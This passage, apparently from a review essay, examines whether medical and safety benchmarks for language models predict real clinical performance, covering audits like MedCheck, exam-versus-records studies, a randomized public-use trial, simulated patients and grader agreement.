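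Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, extended this kind of audit to medical benchmarks. Their checklist, MedCheck, draws on BetterBench and also has 46 criteria, divided into five phases: design, dataset, technical implementation, validity, and documentation and governance. Each benchmark scores 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. From 482 candidate publications they chose 56 benchmarks, favouring older ones with at least 50 citations and newer ones that top venues had accepted or that covered a new kind of task. The results therefore describe prominent benchmarks, and the average home-made test may well be worse.

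Half of the 56 did not align with any formal medical standard, such as the International Classification of Diseases. Nineteen (34%) assessed a single dimension, such as accuracy. For several other criteria, the paper gives a headline figure in its main text and a breakdown in its appendix:

| Criterion | Headline: share that fall short | Not met | Partly met | Fully met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with contamination | 88% | 45% | 48% | 7% |
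| Considers safety and fairness | 45% | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Tests robustness, such as coping with typing errors | 89% | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Tests whether the model admits uncertainty | 91% | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| Shows a link between scores and clinical performance | none given | 45% | 53% | 2% |

The figures in the main text and appendix don't quite match, and the difference matters for contamination. According to the main text, 88% of benchmarks fail to address it, which suggests that nearly all the developers ignored the problem. By the appendix's count, about half did something about it, but not enough. For safety and fairness, the headline figure of 45% makes the field look better than it is, since only 14% of the benchmarks explicitly tested either. All these percentages are best treated as approximate.

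The bottom row matters most to a hospital, and only one of the 56 benchmarks (2%) earned full marks there. Full marks required only preliminary evidence, such as a small clinical study or a check of models' answers against experts' judgments. For the other 55, the developers either discussed the link in theory or did not mention it.

Chen and colleagues also publish a complete set of marks for one benchmark. They don't name it, but the description fits MedQA, a collection of 61,097 questions from medical licensing exams. It scored 51 out of 92 (55%) overall, but only 2 out of 12 in the validity phase, where it got no points for realistic scenarios, a link with clinical performance, or statistical tests. Full marks for criteria such as peer review and a working feedback channel raised its total. Because every criterion counts equally, a feedback channel adds as much to the total as evidence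 that scores reflect clinical performance.

Some of the marks are also hard to defend. For example, MedQA got full marks on the representative data criterion for reporting the length and type of its questions, although the criterion gives patients' age and disease as examples of what to analyse.

### Safety benchmarks outside medicine

A hospital may also see scores from general safety benchmarks, which test whether a model will produce harmful content. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of these and found that 81% tested only for known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts designed to get around a model's rules. 68% used a single message and reply, though a patient may reveal a crisis gradually over a long conversation. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation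 or social standard.

The scoring was also crude. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass rate, which counts a mildly rude reply and instructions for suicide as one failure each. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements.

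As a partial remedy, they propose weighting each failure rate by how often real users make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a large sample of real conversations, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.93% were for sexual content. Multiplying these shares by the proportion of test requests the model did not refuse gives an estimate of how often it would comply in real use, which is about one self-harm request in every 100,000 messages and nine requests for sexual content in every 1,000. These estimates differ by a factor of about 800, although the two refusal rates look fairly similar.

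The published table gives 1.2 per 1,000 for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula, and its figure for violence is also wrong. The idea is sound despite these errors, but a hospital would need the frequencies among its own patients and would have to weigh severity, because one bad reply about self-harm may matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark to illustrate their advice, using mental health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, they estimate that the potential harm from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol is about 14 times that from Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, even though both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The difference comes mainly from an assumption that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate could help a health ministry decide which company to contact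 first, but a clinic choosing between the two models should look at the failure rates.

### Asking what an instrument measures

A checklist can confirm that a benchmark defines what it measures without confirming that its tasks fit the definition. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) examined that fit for one construct, reasoning over a patient's records. They divided it into six parts, identified which parts each existing rubric or benchmark measures, and found that none measures all six.

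| Part of clinical reasoning | Closest existing instruments | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising the patient's problem | IDEA, R-IDEA and ART, designed for human trainees | Whether they work on AI answers |
| Weighing diagnoses and treatments | HealthBench, MedR-Bench, ER-Reason | Whether the stated reasons led to the answer |
| Following a record over time | TIMER-Eval | Whether the model recognises that a later entry replaces an earlier one |
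| Changing the answer when a key fact changes | MamaBench | Other specialties than maternal and child health, and long records |
| Expressing the right degree of doubt | SCT-Bench and a 2026 benchmark on diagnostic uncertainty | Whether the doubt changes as records accumulate |
| Giving reasons that match how the model reached its answer | One study that removed reasoning steps one at a time | Anything beyond multiple-choice questions |

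The gap in the third row shows why this approach is useful. TIMER-Eval tests whether a model gets the chronology right, but not whether it accounts for a later entry that cancels an earlier one. For example, if a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy in 2019 and an allergy clinic rules it out in 2024, a model could put both entries in the right order and still advise against penicillin. A hospital that wants an AI system to summarise long records would have to test for this error itself.

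A benchmark's name can also misdescribe what it measures. DR.BENCH is short for "diagnostic reasoning benchmark", but its developers score it with ROUGE-L and F1, which mostly measure an answer's overlap with a reference answer. Jiang and colleagues cite it as a warning against taking benchmark names at face value.

One person screened the sources for their map, the team did not keep a complete search log, and the map's six parts are provisional. Like many of the reviews in the previous section, theirs leads to a proposal for a new instrument, although they state clearly that it is an unvalidated design.

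Two papers from late 2026 apply statistical tests to safety benchmarks instead of checklists. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examines HarmBench, one of five benchmarks that the HELM Safety suite averages into a single score. It runs two tests of whether HarmBench measures a single trait, the tendency to decline harmful requests. One test uses the pattern of models' responses, and the other uses evidence from outside the benchmark. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* separates the design choices behind several benchmarks to see how each affects validity. It also cites Ren and colleagues' finding that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. This is a problem of discriminant validity, because a company could improve its "safety" score just by releasing a more capable model.

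Tests like these are closer to what psychologists do with a new questionnaire, and they can reveal problems missing from a benchmark's documentation. They don't show whether systems that score well cause less harm in use.

### The audits by their own standard

The auditors ask benchmark developers for reliable scoring and evidence of validity, so it is fair to ask the same of them.

Bean and colleagues had a second reviewer read 46 of the papers they reviewed. The two reviewers gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average, for an average score of 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They call this moderate, which is reasonable for the average, but agreement varied widely between questions. On the yes-or-no question of whether a paper defined what it measured, the reviewers agreed 53.7% of the time, for a score of 0.073, which is barely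 better than chance. The finding that 78.2% of papers gave a definition is therefore much less reliable than its precision suggests. Agreement was also low on whether a definition was contested (0.317) and on whether developers had assessed their benchmark's validity (0.305). Bean and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these figures, which let readers see which findings to trust.

Another concern is that a language model proposed MedCheck's scores and, for most benchmarks, only one person checked them. GPT-4o with web search read each benchmark's documents and suggested scores with explanations. Three researchers in language processing, all with experience in clinical informatics, then divided the 56 benchmarks among themselves and revised the scores, meeting weekly to settle uncertain cases. Before the main round, all three scored the same five benchmarks and agreed well (0.78).

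The model's proposed mark may influence the person checking it. Chen and colleagues reply that people miss evidence in long documents, and that the model finds the relevant passages while a person verifies them. This argument is persuasive for factual items, such as whether a benchmark has a licence, but less so for judgments, such as whether a scenario is realistic. Having someone score a few benchmarks without seeing the model's marks would have shown how much those marks influenced the result.

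Nobody has shown that benchmarks with high audit scores are better at predicting how AI systems perform in use. Chen and colleagues ran two tests of something close to this, each with three benchmarks and three AI models. One compared each benchmark's MedCheck score with how closely its results followed those on MedSafetyBench, a test of medical safety. The correlation was 0.970, but it was based on only three data points and had a p-value of 0.156, meaning that a correlation this strong would occur about one time in six even if the two were unrelated. MedSafetyBench is also one of the 56 benchmarks in the audit, so the "ground truth" was another benchmark and not a record of harm. Chen and colleagues call this test a proof of concept and say that it needs independent validation against clinical outcomes.

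The other attempt used 100 written cases from the *JAMA* Clinical Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles for doctors. The correlation was 0.975, with a p-value of 0.144. Chen and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with higher MedCheck scores are "significantly more effective" at capturing skills that transfer to the clinic, but the result is not statistically significant. The underlying scores also support MedCheck less than the correlation does. COGNET-MD, which had the lowest audit score of the three benchmarks (0.35), ranked the models in the same order as the *JAMA* cases did. BRIDGE, which had the highest (0.83), gave the top two models identical scores. A hospital choosing the best of the three models would therefore have done better with COGNET-MD than with BRIDGE.

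A proper test of whether benchmarks with better audit scores are better predictors of performance in use would need dozens of benchmarks, each with data on how well its scores predict that performance. No such test has been done, because there is almost nothing to compare the audit scores with. MedCheck found evidence of a link with clinical performance for only one of 56 medical benchmarks.

### Ruling a benchmark out

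The best argument for audits is that a checklist can expose a disqualifying flaw even if its total score measures nothing. Reuel and colleagues claim only to offer "minimum quality assurances". They admit that, because their criteria are weighted equally, developers could raise their scores by meeting the easy ones first, but argue that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none.

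This defence works well for some criteria. If a chatbot learned the test questions during training, its 92% score is poor evidence of how it will answer new ones, even if the benchmark is otherwise good. If a benchmark has no items about emergencies, a high score on it cannot show that a chatbot handles emergencies. A hospital can act on either fact without knowing whether audit scores predict anything.

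Some failed criteria don't justify rejecting a benchmark. A missing licence is a legal nuisance, and a missing maintenance plan is a reason to check the benchmark's date. A low mark may also reflect poor documentation rather than a poor benchmark, because MedCheck's scorers gave 0 when they found no information and the lower mark when a description was vague. For example, a benchmark built from private hospital records might be free of contamination even though its developers never discussed it. The sensible response to a zero on a serious item is to ask the developers about it, and to reject the benchmark if they confirm the flaw or cannot answer.

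## Whether test scores predict performance with real patients and users

Few teams have collected results for the same AI models both on a benchmark and in a setting closer to actual use. Those that did compared exam scores with results on patients' records, results from other published studies, or how well ordinary people did when they asked a chatbot for help.

### Exam questions matched to patient records

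Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, against records from a large academic medical centre. They classified the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and looked up its standard code. For each question, they then found ten real patients whose doctors' notes listed the same drug or diagnosis, such as pulmonary embolism, under "Assessment and Plan", where doctors record their conclusions and next steps.

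Seven models attempted both the questions and the real cases. The team's measure of prediction is a conditional probability:

α = P(right on the real case | right on the matching exam question)

α would be close to 1 if the exam perfectly predicted performance on real cases. If the exam had no predictive value, α would equal the model's overall accuracy on real cases, because a model that answered correctly on the exam would be no more likely to get the patient's case right.

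GPT-4 came close to the second possibility. It got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the real cases. It got 29% of the real cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly, so a correct exam answer barely predicted a correct answer on the real case. Llama 3 did worse on the exam (54%) and better on real cases (48%), with an α of 0.56.

Alaa and colleagues conclude that α was little better than overall accuracy. However, overall accuracy is a misleading comparison, because it already includes the cases that follow a right exam answer. A better comparison is with β, the model's accuracy on cases whose exam question it got wrong. The published figures are enough to estimate it:

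overall accuracy = α × (share of questions right) + β × (share of questions wrong)

For GPT-4, 0.28 = 0.29 × 0.71 + β × 0.29, so β is about 0.26. The last column of the table gives β for every model, calculated the same way. The calculation assumes that α and overall accuracy cover the same set of cases, and rounding could shift β by a few points.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Accuracy on real cases | α (after a right exam answer) | β (after a wrong exam answer) |
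|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

GPT-4 is the exception. The four models in the bottom rows were 27 to 36 percentage points more accurate on real cases after a right exam answer than after a wrong one. The exam questions therefore gave some indication of which real cases a model would get right, although most of these models failed more than half the time even after a right answer.

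Exam scores were a poor guide for a hospital choosing between models. Across the seven models, the correlation between exam accuracy and accuracy on real cases was about −0.06. With so few models, the true correlation could be well above or below zero, but a committee that chose the model with the best exam score would have passed over three that did better on real cases. GPT-4 has the top MedQA score in the preprint's text, but PMY MedLlama has it in the table. Either way, the models rank differently on the exam and on real cases.

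Alaa and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and point out two weaknesses. Matching cases by their correct answer may not pair similar cases, because two cases can share a diagnosis and have little else in common. GPT-4 also failed to respond to a notably high share of the real notes. If the team counted those as errors, the 28% partly reflects GPT-4's failure to respond rather than its medical knowledge. Another limitation is that a model was scored as right if it agreed with the doctor's decision, whether or not that decision helped the patient.

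The team also looked for reasons accuracy fell on real cases. The notes mentioned far more medical concepts than the exam questions did, and many of those concepts were irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also has too many questions on diagnosis and too few on treatment, and it lists possible answers, which real cases don't. When the team added more options to the exam questions, every model's accuracy fell.

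### Comparisons across published studies

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 published results for 85 models from 168 studies of clinical tasks and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA scores had the highest correlation with clinical performance, at 0.59, which looks much more encouraging than the result from the hospital records.

But most of the "clinical performance" results came from other tests. Multiple-choice questions accounted for 66% of them, quizzes for 23% and specialists' board exams for 16%. A correlation between two exams is evidence of convergent validity, which is a weaker claim than prediction. MedQA's correlation was lower for tasks less like exams, including communication with patients, overall management and extracting information from records.

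In Kim and Yoon's chart, two non-medical benchmarks also correlated with clinical performance. The correlation was 0.54 for GSM8K, which tests grade-school mathematics, and 0.52 for HumanEval, which tests programming. The most likely explanation is that stronger models do better on almost every written test, so much of MedQA's correlation with clinical performance reflects general ability. The figures are also rough, because Kim and Yoon had to estimate about 42% of the medical benchmark scores, and the average clinical task had results for fewer than four models.

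*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, classifies 39 medical benchmarks as 21 tests of knowledge, 15 tests of practice and three hybrids. Leading models scored 84–90% on exam-style questions but only 45–69% on practice benchmarks. The review concludes that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness."

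The gap is poor evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. The two ranges come from different benchmarks with different questions and scoring rules, which is why the reviewers did not pool them. One of the practice benchmarks, DiagnosisArena, uses cases from ten leading medical journals, and models might score 46% on it because journals tend to publish difficult cases. The figure for HealthBench is a score on a rubric, not a percentage of correct answers. The reviewers also classified some benchmarks oddly, counting a set of Swedish licensing questions as practice. For another practice benchmark, CSEDB, the review reports maximum scores of 0.912 for safety and 0.861 for effectiveness, well above the supposed range.

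More fundamentally, a drop in the average score does not show whether exams predict performance with patients. If every model scored 30 points lower with patients than on the exam, the exam would still rank them perfectly. A better comparison, which the review cites in passing, kept the medical task the same and changed only the format. Diagnostic accuracy was 82% when a model read a written case and 62.7% when it had to gather the same kind of information in conversation. This supports the idea that exams leave out the important work of getting the facts from a patient.

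### What happened when people used the models

Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomized study of this problem, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

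Each participant had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without telling them which. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

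The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
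| Participant chose the right course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing a course of action, so GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 on this question when tested alone brought its users no clear benefit. Command R+ ranked last at naming conditions when tested alone and first when people used it, although the differences between the models in conversation are within the margins of error.

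Much of the drop in performance appears in the second row of the table. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, down from about 95% when they had the whole scenario. Participants often left out necessary information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that gave only part of it, and in seven of those the participant added more later.

Participants then failed to use much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate (38.7%), so participants were not good at picking out the best suggestion. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the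 other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The drop from 95% to below 34.5% somewhat exaggerates the loss in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The participants were also healthy people reading about symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them better or worse. But neither point explains why people with chatbots did worse than people with a search engine, since both groups read the same scenarios and were scored the same way.

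To see whether an exam would have predicted these results, Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's accuracy on the questions with the accuracy of the participants using it, and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

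AIhub's *healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) attributes this gap to hidden assumptions about the task, such as that patients will type in every relevant symptom, and about the outcome, such as that patients who read good advice will follow it. The article proposes BenchmarkCards, a format in which developers would state these assumptions so that buyers can check them. A hospital could check them before the format is widely used by asking the vendor both who wrote the test messages and what happened after the chatbot replied.

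### Simulated patients

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new model is slow, so many developers have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues also tested this method. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three chatbots. They ran ten conversations for each pairing of scenario and chatbot, 300 in all.

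The simulated patients did better than the real participants. They chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the real participants, and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

A simulation that overestimates people's scores could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. Bean and colleagues checked this with a regression, which estimates how much the human score rises for each point the simulated score rises. A coefficient of 1 would mean that when simulated patients score ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people also score ten points higher on average, and 0 would mean no relationship.

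| Chatbot | Choosing the course of action | Naming relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation did not predict how accurately people named conditions. The coefficients for the course of action look small partly because nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%. With such scores, a coefficient of 0.33 means that people were about 33 percentage points more accurate on scenarios the simulated patients got right than on those they got wrong, which would be a useful warning. But each estimate is based on only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are so wide that only the result for GPT-4o is clearly above zero.

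This experiment used one simulated patient with one set of instructions. A better simulation, perhaps one trained on real conversations to forget symptoms and ignore advice, might predict human results better, but its developers would have to show this by comparing its results with those of real people, as Bean and colleagues did. Until they do, a vendor's report that a chatbot handled 10,000 simulated patients is weak evidence of how it would perform with real ones.

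### Right answers without the evidence

One reason exam scores don't carry over may be that models can earn marks in ways that would not work in a clinic. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) looked for this by taking questions that combine a short case description with a medical image, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, and removing the images.

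Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. These scores alone might not indicate a problem, since a good description can be enough for a diagnosis. So the team selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. With the images removed, GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 37.1%, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

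GPT-4o had the lowest score on the same questions, 3.4%, because it usually declined to answer, even though a hospital would want a system to decline when it has not received the scan.

Gu and colleagues then changed the answer options to find out where the extra marks came from. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%, the level expected from guessing. It had apparently been using the familiar set of options as a clue. In another test, they replaced the images in 40 questions so that a different option became correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

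The paper's abstract also says that models change their answers after trivial changes to the question. GPT-5's results support this mainly when the image is missing. With the image present, shuffling the answer options raised the model's accuracy slightly, from 66.3% to 70.9%.

None of these tests measured performance in use, so they can't show how much a benchmark score overstates a model's value to patients. They do show that some of the score comes from the test's format. This fits the finding by Alaa and colleagues that accuracy falls as the number of answer options grows, which matters in practice because a model assessing a patient with a cough isn't given five diagnoses to choose from.

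### Strong results on real cases

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (*Science*, 2026), in which Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, on five sets of written cases and compared it with hundreds of doctors. On one set, about managing a patient's care, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources. On difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3% of the time.

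The team then moved from written cases to 76 real patients at the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full o1 model, GPT-4o and two experienced doctors each suggested diagnoses at three stages of care, using the text of the health records. Two other doctors rated the suggestions without being told whether a person or a model had written them, and they could almost never tell.

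| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage was largest at triage, when doctors have the least information. There it led the better of the two doctors by nine patients out of 76. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department."

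The results for OpenAI's reasoning models are serious evidence that success on written cases is meaningful. The models did very well on the written cases and also did well on unedited records, where they should have struggled if the argument about messy notes were right. o1 also outperformed GPT-4o on the real patients, in line with o1-preview's lead over the older GPT-4 on several of the written tests.

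The study tested only two models on the emergency cases, so it can't show how reliably better scores on cases predict better results with patients. Its real-world part was also further from practice than the headlines suggested. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, without making decisions in real time or managing patients. Brodeur and colleagues agree, and call it a proof of concept. They note that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgently to treat someone and where to send them, and that a precise diagnosis can wait.

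No doctor or patient used the model's answers in this study. Earlier experiments, cited in the study for comparison, suggest that this omission matters even when the users are doctors. On six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. Access to the model gave doctors little of its advantage, much as Bean and colleagues found with the public.

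### Benchmarks built from real records

Developers can build benchmarks from hospital data if exam questions are too tidy. The review of 39 benchmarks describes three approaches that partly do this. MedHELM combines 35 benchmarks, 18 of them new, to cover 121 clinical tasks that 29 clinicians checked. MedAgentBench puts a model inside a virtual record system with data from Stanford Hospital and gives it 300 tasks. The best model completed about 70% of them. LLMEval-Med mixes questions from electronic records with scenarios written by experts.

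ER-Reason, which Jiang and colleagues describe in their map of clinical reasoning tests, uses 25,174 notes from 3,437 emergency patients. In one part, the model sees a case step by step and judges how much more or less likely each new fact makes a diagnosis. Doctors supplied 2,555 judgments for comparison. A single exam question cannot measure how well a model revises a diagnosis as facts arrive.

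These benchmarks resemble clinical work more closely than MedQA does, so their scores are more plausible as evidence, but that doesn't show that they predict performance with real patients. Alaa and colleagues observe that even MedHELM involves design choices that need checking. A benchmark built from notes also starts after a doctor has questioned the patient and written down what mattered, so it would miss most of the failures in the study by Bean and colleagues. It is much better suited to testing a tool that summarises records for doctors than a chatbot that answers patients.

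### From better plans to healthier patients

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trials that come closest to measuring harm to patients, which hospitals ultimately want to reduce. In randomised studies in general medicine, cardiology and remote specialist consultations, doctors wrote better management plans with help from a language model.

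The two most informative studies were done in working primary care clinics. In a quality-improvement study, clinicians with an AI system made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. A later trial randomly assigned groups to essentially the same system. Documentation and treatment plans improved again, but the researchers found no statistically significant reduction in the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days.

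A non-significant result doesn't prove that the system had no effect on patients. Many people recover whatever their plan, so a trial may need to be very large to detect an effect on the few whose outcome depends on it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat better plans as equivalent to better health. A vendor makes a similar mistake if it treats a higher benchmark score as equivalent to a better plan.

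Bergamaschi and colleagues, at Google Research, built a benchmark from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, and used it to test nine primary care doctors on 200 written scenarios. The share of plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after the doctors reviewed AI recommendations, mostly because they left out fewer things. These doctors clearly benefited from the model's advice, unlike the doctors with GPT-4 in the earlier experiments. But a Gemini model graded the plans, using the same reference work that had supplied the questions, and it is unknown whether patients would have done better. Bergamaschi and colleagues also cite evidence that models recommend more tests and referrals than doctors do, which can raise a score for completeness while adding to patients' costs.

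None of these trials compared AI systems with different benchmark scores, so they provide evidence about the systems but don't show whether benchmark scores predict performance. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that many systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. It recommends using benchmarks to find candidates and prospective studies to justify deployment. That seems sensible, although the evidence from MedQA suggests that benchmarks may also be unreliable for finding candidates.

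### Whether newer models change the picture

Vendors can fairly object that most of the models in these studies are obsolete. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and Alaa and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 3. A hospital buying a chatbot in late 2026 will get a much more capable model, so the 28% and 34% figures may not apply to it.

The objection is weaker against the finding that exam scores predict little. Bean and colleagues write that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether the gains will reach users or only widen the gap. A newer model may ask better follow-up questions and state its main recommendation more clearly, which would fix the two weak points in the conversations. But patients will still leave out symptoms that seem unimportant to them.

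Exam scores are also likely to become less useful as models approach the maximum. OpenAI's o1-preview already scored 96% on MedQA, and when all the leading models score close to that, the remaining differences may be mostly due to chance or errors in the questions. The exam could still be used to rule out a very weak model, but it would be little help in ranking the good ones.

Studies of more recent models have had mixed results. Gu and colleagues found that performance improved modestly from one generation to the next, even under their stress tests, but the weaknesses persisted. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on cases with added noise, contradictions or emotional language. All four recognised urgent cases equally well under these conditions, but in five of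 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgment that the other three kept. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study of 21 frontier models on 29 written cases. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the early stage, when they should have kept several possibilities open. Patients are usually at that early stage when they first message a chatbot.

These studies show that newer models still have weaknesses that an average score can hide. None of the studies compares the scores with results among users, so they don't test whether the scores predict those results. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Bean and colleagues' experiment that uses 2026 models.

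Such a repeat need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, though the doctors' time and the software would add to that. A company that sells medical chatbots could afford to run the same ten scenarios with six current models and several hundred people for each. If people made the best decisions with the models that had the best benchmark scores, the company would have evidence that exam scores alone cannot provide: that benchmark scores predict how well people decide with a model's help, at least in written scenarios.

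## Whether graders agree, and what average scores hide

A multiple-choice exam can be graded with an answer key, but somebody has to read a chatbot's reply to a patient and judge whether it is good. Many different replies could acceptably tell a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, and many others could include that advice but make it hard to find among paragraphs about indigestion. The scores from a framework that uses open-ended questions are therefore only as reliable as the graders' judgment.

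A framework cannot be valid if one grader routinely gives a reply 9 out of 10 and another gives it 4. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outside outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If the reliability is 0.50, the highest possible correlation with harm to patients is about 0.71, however well the developers chose the questions.

### Agreement beyond chance

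Suppose two nurses each read the same 100 chatbot replies and pass or fail every one. Each nurse passes 90, and they give the same verdict on 90. That sounds reassuring, but two nurses who passed 90% of replies at random, without reading them, would also agree most of the time. They would both pass 81% (0.90 × 0.90) and both fail 1% (0.10 × 0.10), so chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far graders get from chance towards perfect agreement:

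kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

This kappa is so low because the nurses agreed mainly on which replies should pass. Both passed 85 replies, both failed five, and they split on the other ten. They therefore agreed on only five of the 15 replies that at least one of them failed, which are the replies a safety test is meant to find.

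Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If each nurse had passed half the replies and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove careless grading when the chatbot rarely fails. Developers can avoid this confusion by publishing the full table of counts, so that readers can calculate each grader's failure rate, the agreement rate and kappa.

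### How well people agree

Medical educators have studied grader agreement for longer than AI researchers have. IDEA is a rubric for the notes that medical students write when they admit a patient to hospital. Jiang and colleagues report its intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between notes rather than between graders. The correlations were 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making, which is good enough for student feedback but not for high-stakes decisions. A later revision, Revised-IDEA, reached 0.84, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 0.90.

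The revision suggests that better-defined criteria help, although the two studies took place in different settings with different trainees. Averaging scores from more graders also helps. If 0.53 is the figure for a single grader, the standard formula predicts about 0.77 for the average of three. But averaging reduces only random disagreement, so it can't correct for something all the graders miss.

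Graders sometimes disagree about the medicine itself. ER-Reason, the emergency benchmark described earlier, reports that doctors gave exactly the same rating of a final diagnosis only 52.6% of the time. Where competent doctors differ about the right course, training the graders won't resolve the disagreement, and developers would do better to accept more than one answer.

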